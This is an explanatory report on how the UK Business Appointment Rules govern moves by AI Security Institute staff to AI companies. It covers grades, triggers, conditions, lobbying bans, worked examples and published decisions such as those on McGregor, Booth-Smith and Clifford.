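# UK Business Appointment Rules and moves from the AI Security Institute to AI companies

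## What the rules are, who they cover and who decides

The UK government's Business Appointment Rules (the Rules) restrict the outside jobs that ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political appointees who advise ministers) can take after leaving. The Rules date from 1975 and belong to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026). They cover many people, including staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before release. Suppose an AISI researcher spends months looking for weaknesses in a company's unreleased models, and then that company or a rival offers the researcher a job. The researcher knows things about the models that outsiders do not, may know what ministers are planning, and still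 has friends in government. The Rules govern whether, when and on what terms the researcher can accept.

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, in the version for civil servants and special advisers, lists three concerns that the government wants to avoid. First, a civil servant might do the job differently in the hope of later work with a particular firm or in a particular sector. For example, a tester who wants to join an AI company might test its model less strictly. Second, a former civil servant might improperly exploit contacts in government or sensitive information. Third, a firm might gain an improper advantage by employing someone who has seen unannounced policy or commercially valuable information about its competitors. The third concern can arise even when everyone behaves well, because a researcher who has learned how a rival's safeguards failed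 will still know this after changing jobs.

The stated aim is to avoid "any reasonable concerns" of these kinds, so appearances matter as well as conduct. But the Cabinet Office also holds that it is in the public interest for experienced officials to be able to work in other sectors, and that unjustified public concern should not hinder them. Applicants therefore usually receive permission with conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying government for the new employer.

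The Rules bind civil servants through their employment. In an older answer to Parliament, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said that departments put the Rules into their staff handbooks, which form part of civil servants' contracts.

### Grades, durations and decision-makers

How strictly the Rules apply depends on a person's grade. The most senior grades form the Senior Civil Service (SCS), which runs from SCS1 (deputy director) through SCS2 (director) and SCS3 (director general) to the permanent secretaries who head departments. The next grades down are Grade 6, Grade 7 and Senior Executive Officer, followed by the more junior grades.

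| Grade on leaving | How long the Rules last | When the leaver must apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 and below | Normally one year; up to two for exceptional roles | Only if a trigger applies | The department |
| SCS1 and SCS2 | Two years | Only if a trigger applies | The department |
| SCS3 and permanent secretary | Two years | For every new job, paid or unpaid | The Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |

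Someone at SCS2 or below must apply if they meet any of seven triggers, such as having had official dealings with the prospective employer in their last two years of service. A researcher who has tested the hiring company's models will almost certainly meet at least one. Time is counted from the last day of paid service, and anyone on temporary promotion at that point is treated as holding the temporary grade. The Cabinet Office tells officials to consult their Secretary of State when a case at SCS1 or SCS2 looks especially sensitive, but the department still makes the decision.

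Special advisers are under a stricter duty, because their contracts require them to apply for approval of any new job except one with their political party. The duty lasts two years after they leave if they rank with the Senior Civil Service, and one year otherwise. The permanent secretary of their old department decides, after taking advice from the Civil Service Commission if the adviser was among the most senior. This matters for ministers' political advisers who worked on AI policy, but hardly at all for AISI's researchers.

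The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) never ruled on most AISI leavers, though press coverage of the revolving door (the movement of people between government and the companies it deals with) has tended to centre on the committee. Among civil servants, ACOBA dealt only with permanent secretaries and directors general (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Departments handle the "vast majority" of applications, according to Gisela Stuart, who as First Civil Service Commissioner leads the body that took over this part of ACOBA's work (Stuart, 2025, *Advising on exits*).

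### What replaced ACOBA

ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, had told MPs that June that it was "next to useless". According to Markson, Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the change, thought it more efficient to give the work to bodies that already oversaw standards in government, and complained that applicants waited weeks or months for an answer, which put people off taking government jobs.

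Two bodies took over ACOBA's work. Former ministers now apply to the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, whose annual report confirmed the transfer (Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, 2026). Sir Laurie Magnus held the post at the handover. Civil servants at director general level and above, and the most senior special advisers, apply through their department to the Civil Service Commission, as the government notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025) sets out. The Commission is the independent statutory body that regulates recruitment into the civil service. Like ACOBA, it advises, and the Prime Minister still makes the final decision on senior civil servants.

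The only part of this reform likely to matter to a research engineer leaving AISI is the Civil Service Commission's new power to check how departments handle cases at lower grades. The Commission planned a first round of audits across 20 ministerial departments (*The Audit Process*, March 2026) and published an initial audit on 17 September 2026. The audits examine how a department handles applications, but the department still decides each one.

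Ministers also asked the Civil Service Commission to recommend changes to the Rules. The Commission announced this work in April 2026 in *Advising on exits* (2026), once it had six months of cases to draw on. It invited public submissions until 1 July through its *BARs Policy Review* (2026). The questions ranged from the purpose of the Rules to whether contracts or sanctions could enforce them. In July a separate watchdog, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, urged the government to modernise the Rules and explore penalties for breaking them, as Allott reported. On 17 November the Civil Service Commission published its review, with recommendations to modernise how senior officials, diplomats and special advisers leave.

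As far as the public record shows, none of this has changed the Rules yet. Both commissions can only make recommendations, and the latest published version of the Rules is the one the Cabinet Office issued on the day ACOBA closed. Ministers now have two sets of recommendations, so the Rules could change, and anyone planning a move in 2027 should check that they are reading the latest version.

### AISI as an employer

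The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It describes itself as a startup inside government, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

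Accounts differ on how much AISI staff learn about those companies. AISI claims privileged access to the companies' "development approaches". *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article that ran under that title in Malaysia's The Star, reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies share their safety work but not their training methods. The difference matters because a rival would probably pay most for the training methods.

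Even on the narrower account, AISI staff know a good deal that would interest a company's competitors. The Star reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that they share their findings with the company concerned but keep much of their research private. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test it. A tester who left for OpenAI or Google DeepMind after that project would closely fit the third concern in the Rules.

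The first concern, that the hope of a job may influence officials' decisions, applies less to AISI than to a regulator. AISI has no regulatory power, so its researchers cannot fine a company or block a release. They could still do a company some favours, because security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Mythos, and a lenient report on a new model would have some value to the company that made it.

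Pay gives AISI staff a reason to move to AI companies. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a government "tour of duty", which implies that they will go back. AISI's contracts also fit that description. The law requires departments to recruit by fair and open competition but allows exceptions for temporary posts, which AISI has often used. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 lists 15 AISI appointees, all on 24-month temporary appointments. The Rules expressly cover civil servants on fixed-term contracts. Some of these people may stay on under new terms, but the Rules will apply to the rest when their appointments end, on a date they could have known when they joined.

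The same list has caused some confusion about seniority because it puts all 15 at "PB2" (Pay Band 2), which is the director's band in the Senior Civil Service. Read literally, that would make a "Software Engineer" and two people titled simply "Research Engineer" directors, subject to the Rules for two years. But according to a footnote, the pay band can refer to the person's salary, the role's grade, or both. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* explained that appointments at that level need the Commission's approval. A high enough salary therefore seems sufficient to put an engineer on the list.

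Other evidence points to lower grades for most technical staff. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, gave the grades of people it had appointed by exception in the summer of 2024. Five were AISI technical staff, of whom four were Senior Executive Officers and one was a Grade 7, all below the Senior Civil Service. The grades of five people from two years ago don't establish the grade of anyone on the later list, but "PB2" beside an engineer's name most likely records a salary rather than a grade.

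A leaver's tier determines whether the Rules apply for one year or two, and whether the department publishes a summary of its decision, which it does only for SCS1 and SCS2. The Rules extend each tier to "equivalents" without defining the word, so a department could decide that someone on a director's salary is equivalent to a director. Even then, the department would decide the case without sending it to the Commission.

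### Secondees, the chair and the advisers

The Rules are less clear about people who work with AISI but are not ordinary employees. They list "civil servants on secondment to other organisations", meaning officials the government has lent out, but do not mention people whom a university or company has lent to AISI. The Civil Service Commission's summary for its 2026 review lists only "those on secondment", which could mean either group.

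There is a decent argument that inward secondees fall under the Rules. The Rules apply to "all civil servants", which would include secondees if they are civil servants while they serve. The Commission counts secondments among its exceptional appointments to the civil service, and DSIT's list of the "civil servants" it appointed by exception in 2024 includes a Grade 7 policy manager for AI marked "Secondee". However, the Rules work through the employment contract, and a secondee's contract may well remain with the home employer. It is also doubtful that returning to that employer counts as a "new appointment". No published source settles the point, so the secondment agreement is the first thing to read.

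It is even harder to tell how the Rules apply to AISI's chair and vice-chair. The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold that stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest in office, but the sale does not settle what a chair may do after leaving. In September 2026 Leung gave up two full-time posts, as chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, to become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), contains nothing about the Rules or the terms of any of these posts. This does not imply anything improper, because departments treat applications as confidential until they publish a decision, and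 the government regards academic posts as lower-risk.

If ministers appointed AISI's chair, vice-chair and outside advisers directly, without a competition, the government's guidance on direct ministerial appointments is relevant. The government first published such guidance on 30 October 2025, according to *Ministers*, a written answer to Parliament (Thomas-Symonds, 2025). In a second answer, Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, said the guidance expanded what the government expects on due diligence, conflicts of interest and transparency. Neither answer covers jobs taken after an appointment ends. It is therefore unclear whether the Rules bind these appointees, and the answer is probably in their letters of appointment.

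### Which department decides since July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, staff leaving AISI at SCS2 or below applied to DSIT under the Rules. On 20 July the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its work among a new business and science department, the culture department and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The AI Taskforce, which reports to Burnham, took over responsibility for AISI, according to *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), by the research firm Verdantix.

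It would be natural for AISI's applications to have moved to the centre of government along with AISI. The Cabinet Office's announcement of Leung's new posts fits that, but it is weak evidence because responsibility for an organisation and the handling of its personnel files can move at different times. The most recent summary of decisions, which the Cabinet Office (2026) published on 24 September, does not settle the question because it covers April to June, before the break-up. It also includes only SCS1 and SCS2, so even later editions would miss most of AISI's technical staff.

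No public source names the department that has decided these cases since July. This also affects people who left AISI before then, because the Rules apply to each new job they take within one or two years of leaving. Someone who left DSIT in the spring of 2026 and now wants to change employers again cannot ask DSIT, because it no longer exists. AISI's human resources staff are the sensible people to ask first, and it is worth getting their answer in writing.

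## Planning and making a move from AISI to an AI company

### Before joining

Anyone who may later want to work for an AI company should ask how the Rules will apply before accepting a job at AISI. Candidates will probably have to raise the subject themselves. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed on 7 June 2026, mentions the Civil Service Code but not the Rules. The text of *Director AISI*, an advert from the same month for one of the institute's two joint leaders, doesn't mention the Rules either, although a longer candidate pack came with it. According to the Civil Service Commission, the First Civil Service Commissioner thinks that joiners should understand what the government will expect of them when they leave. Candidates are in a good position to insist on clear answers, since the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government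 priority* (2026) describes the people AISI recruits as "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields".

The offer letter should state the civil service grade, which determines whether the Rules apply for one year or two. Total pay is a poor guide to grade because AISI's advertised salaries combine a base salary with a technical allowance. The top two levels have the same base of £71,525 and differ only in the allowance, so the base probably depends on grade and the allowance on the market for AI skills.

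It also matters whether the post is permanent, fixed-term or a secondment. Someone on a 24-month appointment will probably be looking for the next job while still testing companies' models. The director is expected to stay at least three years, but the advert says this does not bind either side. The rules may also change before someone who starts a two-year contract in early 2027 leaves.

Anyone with shares or options in an AI company should ask whether they must sell, and at what price. When Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he agreed not to hold investments directly related to the work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He sold his holdings in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from his stake in Stability AI. He sold the shares at their value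 when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside businesses.

Those terms were for a chair who kept working as a technology investor, and AISI may ask less of a research engineer. But on similar terms, a former Anthropic or OpenAI employee could give up a lot of money if the shares rose between joining AISI and selling them.

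### While in post

It is worth keeping a log of dealings with AI companies from the first week, with the date, people and purpose of each, because few people could later recall everything an application under the Rules requires. Applicants must describe every post they held in their last five years of service, and the nature and frequency of any official contact they have ever had with the prospective employer, including speeches and conversations at industry events. They must also describe their dealings with its competitors over their last two years. The log should stay on AISI's own systems, because a private list of confidential material would itself be a problem.

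The log should also cover grants. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams, and an official who helped choose the teams would have to declare this before joining one of the recipients.

Once a particular company becomes a realistic prospect, a researcher should tell their manager and ask to come off work that involves it. The Rules do not spell out this step, but it addresses the worry that the hope of a job will influence an official's work. The department can easily defend the move if the researcher stops testing the company's models the day after first talking to its recruiter, but will find it much harder if the researcher approves a favourable report on those models the same week. Coming off work on the company's rivals as well would limit how much recent confidential information the researcher takes to the new job, though it might leave them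 little to do at AISI.

### Checking an offer against the seven triggers

The table paraphrases the Cabinet Office's seven triggers and describes how each is likely to apply to someone who tests models at AISI.

| Trigger | Period that counts | Likely effect for an AISI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop policy affecting the employer, or had access to unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting it | Last two years of service | Likely for anyone who briefed ministers or saw unpublished results on the employer's models |
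| Was responsible for regulatory or other decisions affecting the employer | Last two years of service | Less likely, though a decision on a grant or contract could count |
| Had any official dealings with the employer | Last two years of service | Almost certain for anyone who worked with the company on a test |
| Had continued or repeated official dealings with the employer | Whole civil service career | Covers a long project that ended more than two years ago |
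| Had access to commercially sensitive information about the employer's competitors | No stated limit | Likely for anyone who tested rivals' unreleased models |
| Will lobby government or make representations to it in the new job | Not applicable | Likely for policy jobs, rare for research jobs |
| Will work as a consultant in a field where they had official dealings with outside bodies | Last two years of service | Likely for freelance testing or advice to AI companies |

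AISI's lack of regulatory power makes little difference here, because it makes only the trigger about decisions less likely to apply. The trigger for "any official dealings" has no threshold of seniority or importance so, as worded, a single working meeting with Anthropic is enough to meet it.

The trigger about competitors can apply to someone who has never dealt with the hiring company. According to AISI's research advert, the work could include reviewing companies' safety arguments before release and comparing several laboratories' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. A researcher who had read traces from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have to apply under the Rules before joining Anthropic, even if a colleague had handled all the work with Anthropic.

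Some people will meet none of the triggers for an application. An engineer who built tools for testing openly available models, and never saw a company's confidential material, might be free to move without applying. The Cabinet Office still expects leavers to confirm with human resources and their line manager that they don't need to apply. A written reply from human resources would be useful if anyone questioned the move later.

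### Making the application

The researcher should contact human resources as soon as discussions with a company become serious, because the Rules set no deadline for the department's answer. They can apply before they have a firm offer by marking the form "speculative".

Until the department approves the job, the applicant must not accept it, announce it or enter into a contract for it. Departments will not normally consider retrospective applications. The ban on contracts seems to cover even a contract that depends on approval, so anyone whose new company wants an early signature should check first. The company also needs to know about the Rules, or it may announce the hire too soon. It is safer not to resign until the department has at least proposed its conditions, because a long waiting period might change the applicant's decision to leave.

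Applicants use one of two forms. The shorter Level 1 form is for lower-risk roles, including unpaid work, charity trusteeships and academic research or teaching. A role does not count as unpaid if the person can expect share options. A job at an AI company therefore needs the longer form, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules Former Crown Servant Application Level 2 Application*.

Much of the Level 2 form concerns government contracts, which many evaluators have never handled. They need to describe their testing work under the questions on official contact and competitors. They must also state whether they answered an advert and, if not, when and how the offer arose. The form has no direct question about unannounced policy that applicants have seen, but the official who countersigns it must assess this. Applicants should therefore mention any such access in the box for other relevant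 information.

The countersigning officer, normally someone in the applicant's management chain, checks the facts, judges how much influence the applicant had over decisions affecting the company, and considers whether the job could look like a reward. Human resources then assesses the application and recommends a decision. The test on the form is whether the department "could defend any appointment against criticism", so a good application helps the manager make that defence.

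If the applicant has had access to commercially sensitive information belonging to the new employer's competitors, the department should normally consult those competitors. If a researcher is going to OpenAI, for example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could hear about the move before it is public. The process is otherwise confidential, so it makes sense to ask human resources which companies it plans to contact, and when.

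When a department intends to impose conditions, it must offer the applicant a chance to discuss them before the final decision. The applicant can then explain that a restriction would make the job impossible, or suggest a narrower one. Special advisers can appeal against a decision, but the Rules do not provide an appeal for other civil servants. After deciding, the department must tell the new employer about any conditions.

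### What conditions a department can impose

Only people at SCS3 and above face a standard set of conditions. They can expect a ban on using privileged information, a two-year ban on lobbying and a ban on working on bids for government contracts or funding. Permanent secretaries also wait at least three months before starting a new job. For SCS2 and below, departments determine the conditions, as the Cabinet Office explains on the Level 1 form. The Civil Service Commission's call for evidence listed much the same conditions without separating them by grade, so they can seem to apply automatically to everyone.

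The condition on **privileged information** has no end date, and former civil servants have a duty of confidentiality even if the department imposes no conditions. They may still use the skills and experience they gained. For example, an evaluator can use a general ability to design tests for dangerous capabilities, but not the unpublished method that defeated a rival company's safeguards. Cases between these two are difficult because a researcher who knows which approaches failed at another company will find it hard not to be guided by that knowledge.

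**Limits on subjects and bids.** A department can require someone to stay out of particular parts of the new employer's business, or out of its commercial dealings with the old department. For example, an AISI leaver might have to stay out of the company's work with AISI for six months. A ban on bids would prevent the leaver from helping the company win government contracts. The standard bid ban for senior officials still allows them to work on the subject of an existing contract, as long as they don't use privileged information or contacts.

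A **waiting period** is meant to put time between the person's last access to official information and their first day in the new job. The delay probably protects details of an unreleased model well, because they lose much of their value once the company releases it. It gives less protection to a rival's long-term research plans.

A department can find a job unsuitable and advise someone not to take it if neither conditions nor a delay would deal with the risk. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a person who has seen commercially sensitive information, as many AISI evaluators have. Applicants who have had access to information that could give the company an unfair advantage must show why the move would not be improper. The Cabinet Office also expects people not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility. At AISI, this is most likely to affect officials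 who managed contracts with AI companies.

Returning to a former career counts in the applicant's favour, because their earlier experience gives the company an obvious reason to hire them other than government secrets or past favours. AISI staff who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind can make this argument, and the application form has a place to describe earlier work in the sector. The argument is weaker for someone who joined AISI straight from a doctorate. It also doesn't address concerns about what a returning employee has learned about the company's rivals while in government.

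### What counts as lobbying

A lobbying ban covers communication with government that is intended to influence a decision, policy, contract or grant in the interests of the leaver or the new employer. The setting makes no difference, so a request over dinner counts as much as one in a meeting. The ban does not stop other contact, and former colleagues can remain friends as long as they don't discuss the company's interests.

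The Cabinet Office's guidance also allows routine contact. A former official may publish research, reply to a formal consultation, supply facts through an existing working arrangement or accept an invitation to a government roundtable. Contact becomes lobbying if the former official approaches government to make introductions or ask for a meeting on the company's behalf, asks for a decision, or promotes the company's position outside a process that government started.

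Suppose a former AISI researcher now works on safety testing at Google DeepMind. Sending AISI the results of an agreed test is probably routine. Asking AISI to postpone its own test or tone down its findings would be lobbying, even if the request were in the same email as the results. If the job involves regular contact with AISI, the applicant should describe that contact on the form and ask the department to confirm in writing what it will allow.

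Jobs in government affairs are harder to reconcile with a lobbying ban. The Cabinet Office expects applicants under a ban not to take in-house lobbying roles. Those who join a lobbying firm must be clearly separated from its lobbying work, and the firm must commit to maintaining that separation.

### Pay during a waiting period

Nobody has a right to be paid during a waiting period. The department should first try to find the person other work for that period. If it has none, it can consider compensation, but it must consult the Cabinet Office about any payment. One factor in that decision is whether the person could reasonably have expected a waiting period. The Rules do not state which way this counts, but someone who knew about the risk when they joined probably has a weaker claim than someone who did not expect it.

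### Two worked cases

These two people are invented, and both have their last day of paid service on 31 March 2027. The conditions are assumptions chosen to show how the dates work.

| | Grade 7 researcher joining a technical team | Deputy director joining a policy team |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed conditions | No part in the company's dealings with AISI for six months | Three-month wait and one-year lobbying ban |
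| Earliest start | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Last day of conditions | 30 September 2027 | 30 June 2027 for the wait, 31 March 2028 for the lobbying ban |
| Last day on which the Rules cover a new job | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2029 |

The researcher, who has tested models from the hiring company and two rivals, hears from a recruiter on 11 January 2027. That week the researcher tells the line manager and human resources, and stops working on the company's models. The researcher submits a speculative application on 25 January. The department consults the two rivals, proposes the six-month condition and approves the job on 15 March. The researcher signs the contract only after this approval, takes a long holiday and starts work on 1 June. The condition still ends on 30 September, so it affects only the first four months of the job. If another company makes an offer in January 2028, the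 researcher must check the triggers again. By April 2028 the Rules no longer cover new jobs, but the duty to protect privileged information remains.

The deputy director needs to apply because the job may involve making representations to government, and probably also because of past dealings with the company. The wait lasts from April to June 2027. The lobbying ban also starts in April, so nine months of it remain if the job begins on 1 July. If the job began on 1 October instead, six months would remain, because the ban would still end on 31 March 2028. Until the ban ends, the deputy director can analyse policy, publish papers and contribute to formal consultations, while colleagues request meetings with ministers and argue the company's case.

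The waiting period and the ban both run from the last day of paid service, which is easy to confuse with the last day at work. Someone who stops work in mid-February and takes six weeks of paid leave is in paid service until the end of March. Moving off sensitive work early does not start either period sooner, but it may help in arguing for a shorter wait.

### Choosing the next job

A research job raises few lobbying questions, but the leaver may directly use what they know about rival companies' models. Moving to a team that works on something else, such as the security of the company's own computers, could reduce that risk. A policy job relies less on technical secrets and more on contacts and knowledge of government plans, so someone hired mainly for their access to ministers will find the first year frustrating under a lobbying ban.

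The Rules also cover jobs at non-profits. A paid executive post at a charity needs the Level 2 form, and because AISI works closely with some non-profit testing groups, an applicant may well have had the official dealings that trigger the Rules. University research is easier because it needs only the Level 1 form, though a paid non-academic job at a university needs the Level 2 form. After a year at a university, a Grade 7 researcher would also normally be outside the period the Rules cover and could move to a company without applying. It is therefore sensible for someone who wants to do academic work anyway to do it before joining a company.

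Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but chose to start a non-profit next. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) explained that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and that his new organisation would research alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, with its computing power and access to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and independent groups could try others, though he accepts that work needing full access to the most advanced models is easiest inside a company.

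Irving also had a moral reason for his earlier choice of government over industry. In *Why I joined AISI*, an essay from his first year there, he wrote that safety work at companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but the trade-off made him uneasy. Readers who don't share that unease, or whose research depends on a company's models, could reasonably choose differently.

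Irving does not discuss the Rules, but he plans to remain an adviser to AISI, and others in his position should settle in advance how such a role would affect them under the Rules. If AISI keeps paying a departing researcher as a civil servant, they may not have reached their last day of paid service, and the period counted from that day may not have started. An adviser who continues to see confidential material also has more to declare before their next move.

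Three months' living costs seems a reasonable minimum to save for the wait between jobs for anyone who has handled rivals' confidential material, and six months' would be more prudent for a senior official or someone whose new job closely overlaps with the old one. No published rule sets an amount. AISI expected to fill its June research post at £85,000 to £95,000, so three months without pay would cost someone in that post roughly £21,000 to £24,000 before tax. The new company can help by keeping the start date flexible. Accepting money from it during the wait could suggest that the job has already begun, so the leaver should ask the department before agreeing to any.

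## What published decisions show about the revolving door

### DSIT's decisions on AI officials

DSIT's lists of decisions are the best public evidence of how a department applies the Rules to officials who worked on AI. They cover ten people who left between early 2025 and March 2026. Six are in the 2025 edition, last updated in March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), and four are in the edition published in June 2026 (DSIT, 2026). DSIT approved all ten moves and imposed no waiting periods. Four of the people had AI in their job titles, and two of those four joined Anthropic.

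| Leaver | Last government post | New job | Days between jobs | Limits on dealings with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | External affairs, Anthropic | 18 | No engagement for three months, and a one-year lobbying ban with wide exceptions |
| Imran Shafi | Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Chief strategy officer, Nscale | Not stated | One-year lobbying ban |
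| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | Technical staff, Anthropic | 1 | None listed |
| Liam Wilkinson | Head of AI incubation | Principal applied AI engineer, Tony Blair Institute | 13 | One-year lobbying ban |

McGregor left on 28 February 2025 and started at Anthropic on 18 March. DSIT took McGregor off live policy work immediately and ruled out any engagement with the UK government until the end of May, about ten weeks into the new job. The lobbying ban lasted until February 2026 but was narrower than the usual one, covering policies that would benefit "Anthropic in particular" and attempts to win funding or contracts. On a literal reading, McGregor could have argued for lighter regulation of every AI developer, because that would not favour Anthropic over its rivals.

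The exceptions were wide too. McGregor could build relationships with officials, share Anthropic's research and work on any subject where the company's interests and the government's were "aligned". A company can describe most of what it wants as aligned with government policy, and the published terms don't specify who decides. McGregor could also work on the memorandum of understanding that Anthropic and the government had signed two weeks before McGregor left. DSIT may have thought the government would gain from having someone at Anthropic who knew how the agreement was meant to work.

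Shafi, who had been a grade higher than McGregor, left on 1 June 2025 and joined Nscale, a British company that supplies computing power for AI. DSIT again required Shafi to withdraw immediately from live policy work. The one-year lobbying ban had no exception for a particular agreement, though it too allowed contact on "matters aligned with government policy".

Lowe left on 1 December 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day. The only conditions listed are to stay out of commercial discussions involving the company while still in government, not to use privileged information, and to check the Rules before taking any other job in the following two years. Lowe's entry is the only one of the ten without a lobbying ban. This may be because a technical job gives someone little reason to lobby, but Wilkinson also took a technical job, at the Tony Blair Institute, and received a one-year ban.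 Perhaps DSIT was more worried about that employer because it advises governments on policy.

Other entries make the pattern harder to explain. A communications director who joined the England and Wales Cricket Board received a one-year lobbying ban, while a deputy director who became head of communications at the charity One Small Thing received a two-year ban. DSIT publishes the conditions but not its reasons, so these differences could reflect careful judgements about each job or which official handled the case.

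### Stricter terms for the most senior leavers

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) set much tighter terms for Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who joined Anthropic's external affairs team in 2025. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from engaging with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office, unless the government contacted him first. He could not advise on government bids or on policies in which he had been specifically involved. Nor could he try to win business for Anthropic by lobbying people in other governments and organisations whom he had met through his government job.

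Booth-Smith seems to have known less about AI policy than McGregor did. He told ACOBA that his only contact with Anthropic had been a May 2023 meeting between the Prime Minister and the heads of three AI companies, which he observed without speaking. More than eleven months had passed since he left office, and the government had changed. McGregor moved 18 days after leaving a job devoted to AI policy.

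Booth-Smith's restrictions lasted two years and McGregor's lasted one, but both periods started on the last day in government, so the time remaining was similar. Booth-Smith had about thirteen months left when ACOBA considered his case, and McGregor had a little over eleven when starting at Anthropic. The main difference was that McGregor could approach officials after three months, whereas Booth-Smith had to wait for officials to approach him.

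His seniority explains some of this, since a call from a former chief of staff is harder for an official to ignore. In October 2025, ACOBA similarly advised Rishi Sunak, the former Prime Minister, not to initiate any engagement with the government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left office.

The Civil Service Commission has taken the same approach since it took over from ACOBA. Its *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited* (2026) concerns Michael Potter, a former government chief digital officer who wanted a part-time role at an AI trade association. Potter had left office 15 months earlier, had never met the association while in office and, according to the Cabinet Office, had no sensitive information that the association would value. The Commission still barred him from lobbying or initiating contact with government for the association until November 2026.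 Unlike DSIT, it published a full letter with its reasons.

### Who is missing from the published lists

None of the ten DSIT entries has an AISI job title. This is weak evidence of how many AISI staff have joined AI companies, because the lists exclude everyone below SCS1, probably including most of AISI's technical staff. There would also be no decision to publish for anyone who met none of the triggers.

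Lowe's entry suggests that DSIT treated at least one senior engineer as equivalent to a deputy director, so a technical leader at AISI with the same standing should also appear in the published decisions. But job titles don't always show where someone worked, so some of the ten may have had dealings with AISI even though their entries don't mention it.

The lists also cannot show how often DSIT refuses permission. DSIT says they cover jobs that former staff have "taken up", so they leave out anyone it refused and anyone who gave up after seeing the conditions. They would show ten approvals out of ten even if DSIT had refused half of all applicants.

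The decisions also come out late. DSIT published its decisions for January to March 2026 on 25 June. If someone had left in January with a three-month ban on contact like McGregor's, the ban would have ended before the public could read about it.

Some entries also contain careless mistakes. The one for Charlie Ogilvie, a deputy director who joined Universities UK, gives the length of the lobbying ban as "6 months/one year" and twice has "[Insert Company Name]" where the employer's name should be. Ogilvie may have received a correct letter, but nobody outside DSIT can tell from this entry when the ban ended.

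### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

The biggest public row over a move from AI policy to an AI company was about Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom the Rules probably did not cover. He wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the Prime Minister on AI. He had also been on AISI's advisory board since November 2023, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), which refers to him as AISI's vice-chair. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, The Stack reported.

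Clifford planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA was an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford would stay out of anything involving the company and that ARIA's executives controlled the agency's purchasing (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

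The government had known about the plan for a month. Officials learned of it on 31 July and agreed safeguards with Clifford in August, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would get no advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

This did not satisfy MPs. Two days after the news became public on 2 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having a person step aside from decisions. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The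 next day Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers to publish their assessments. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether they would review the rules on moves from senior policy roles to technology companies.

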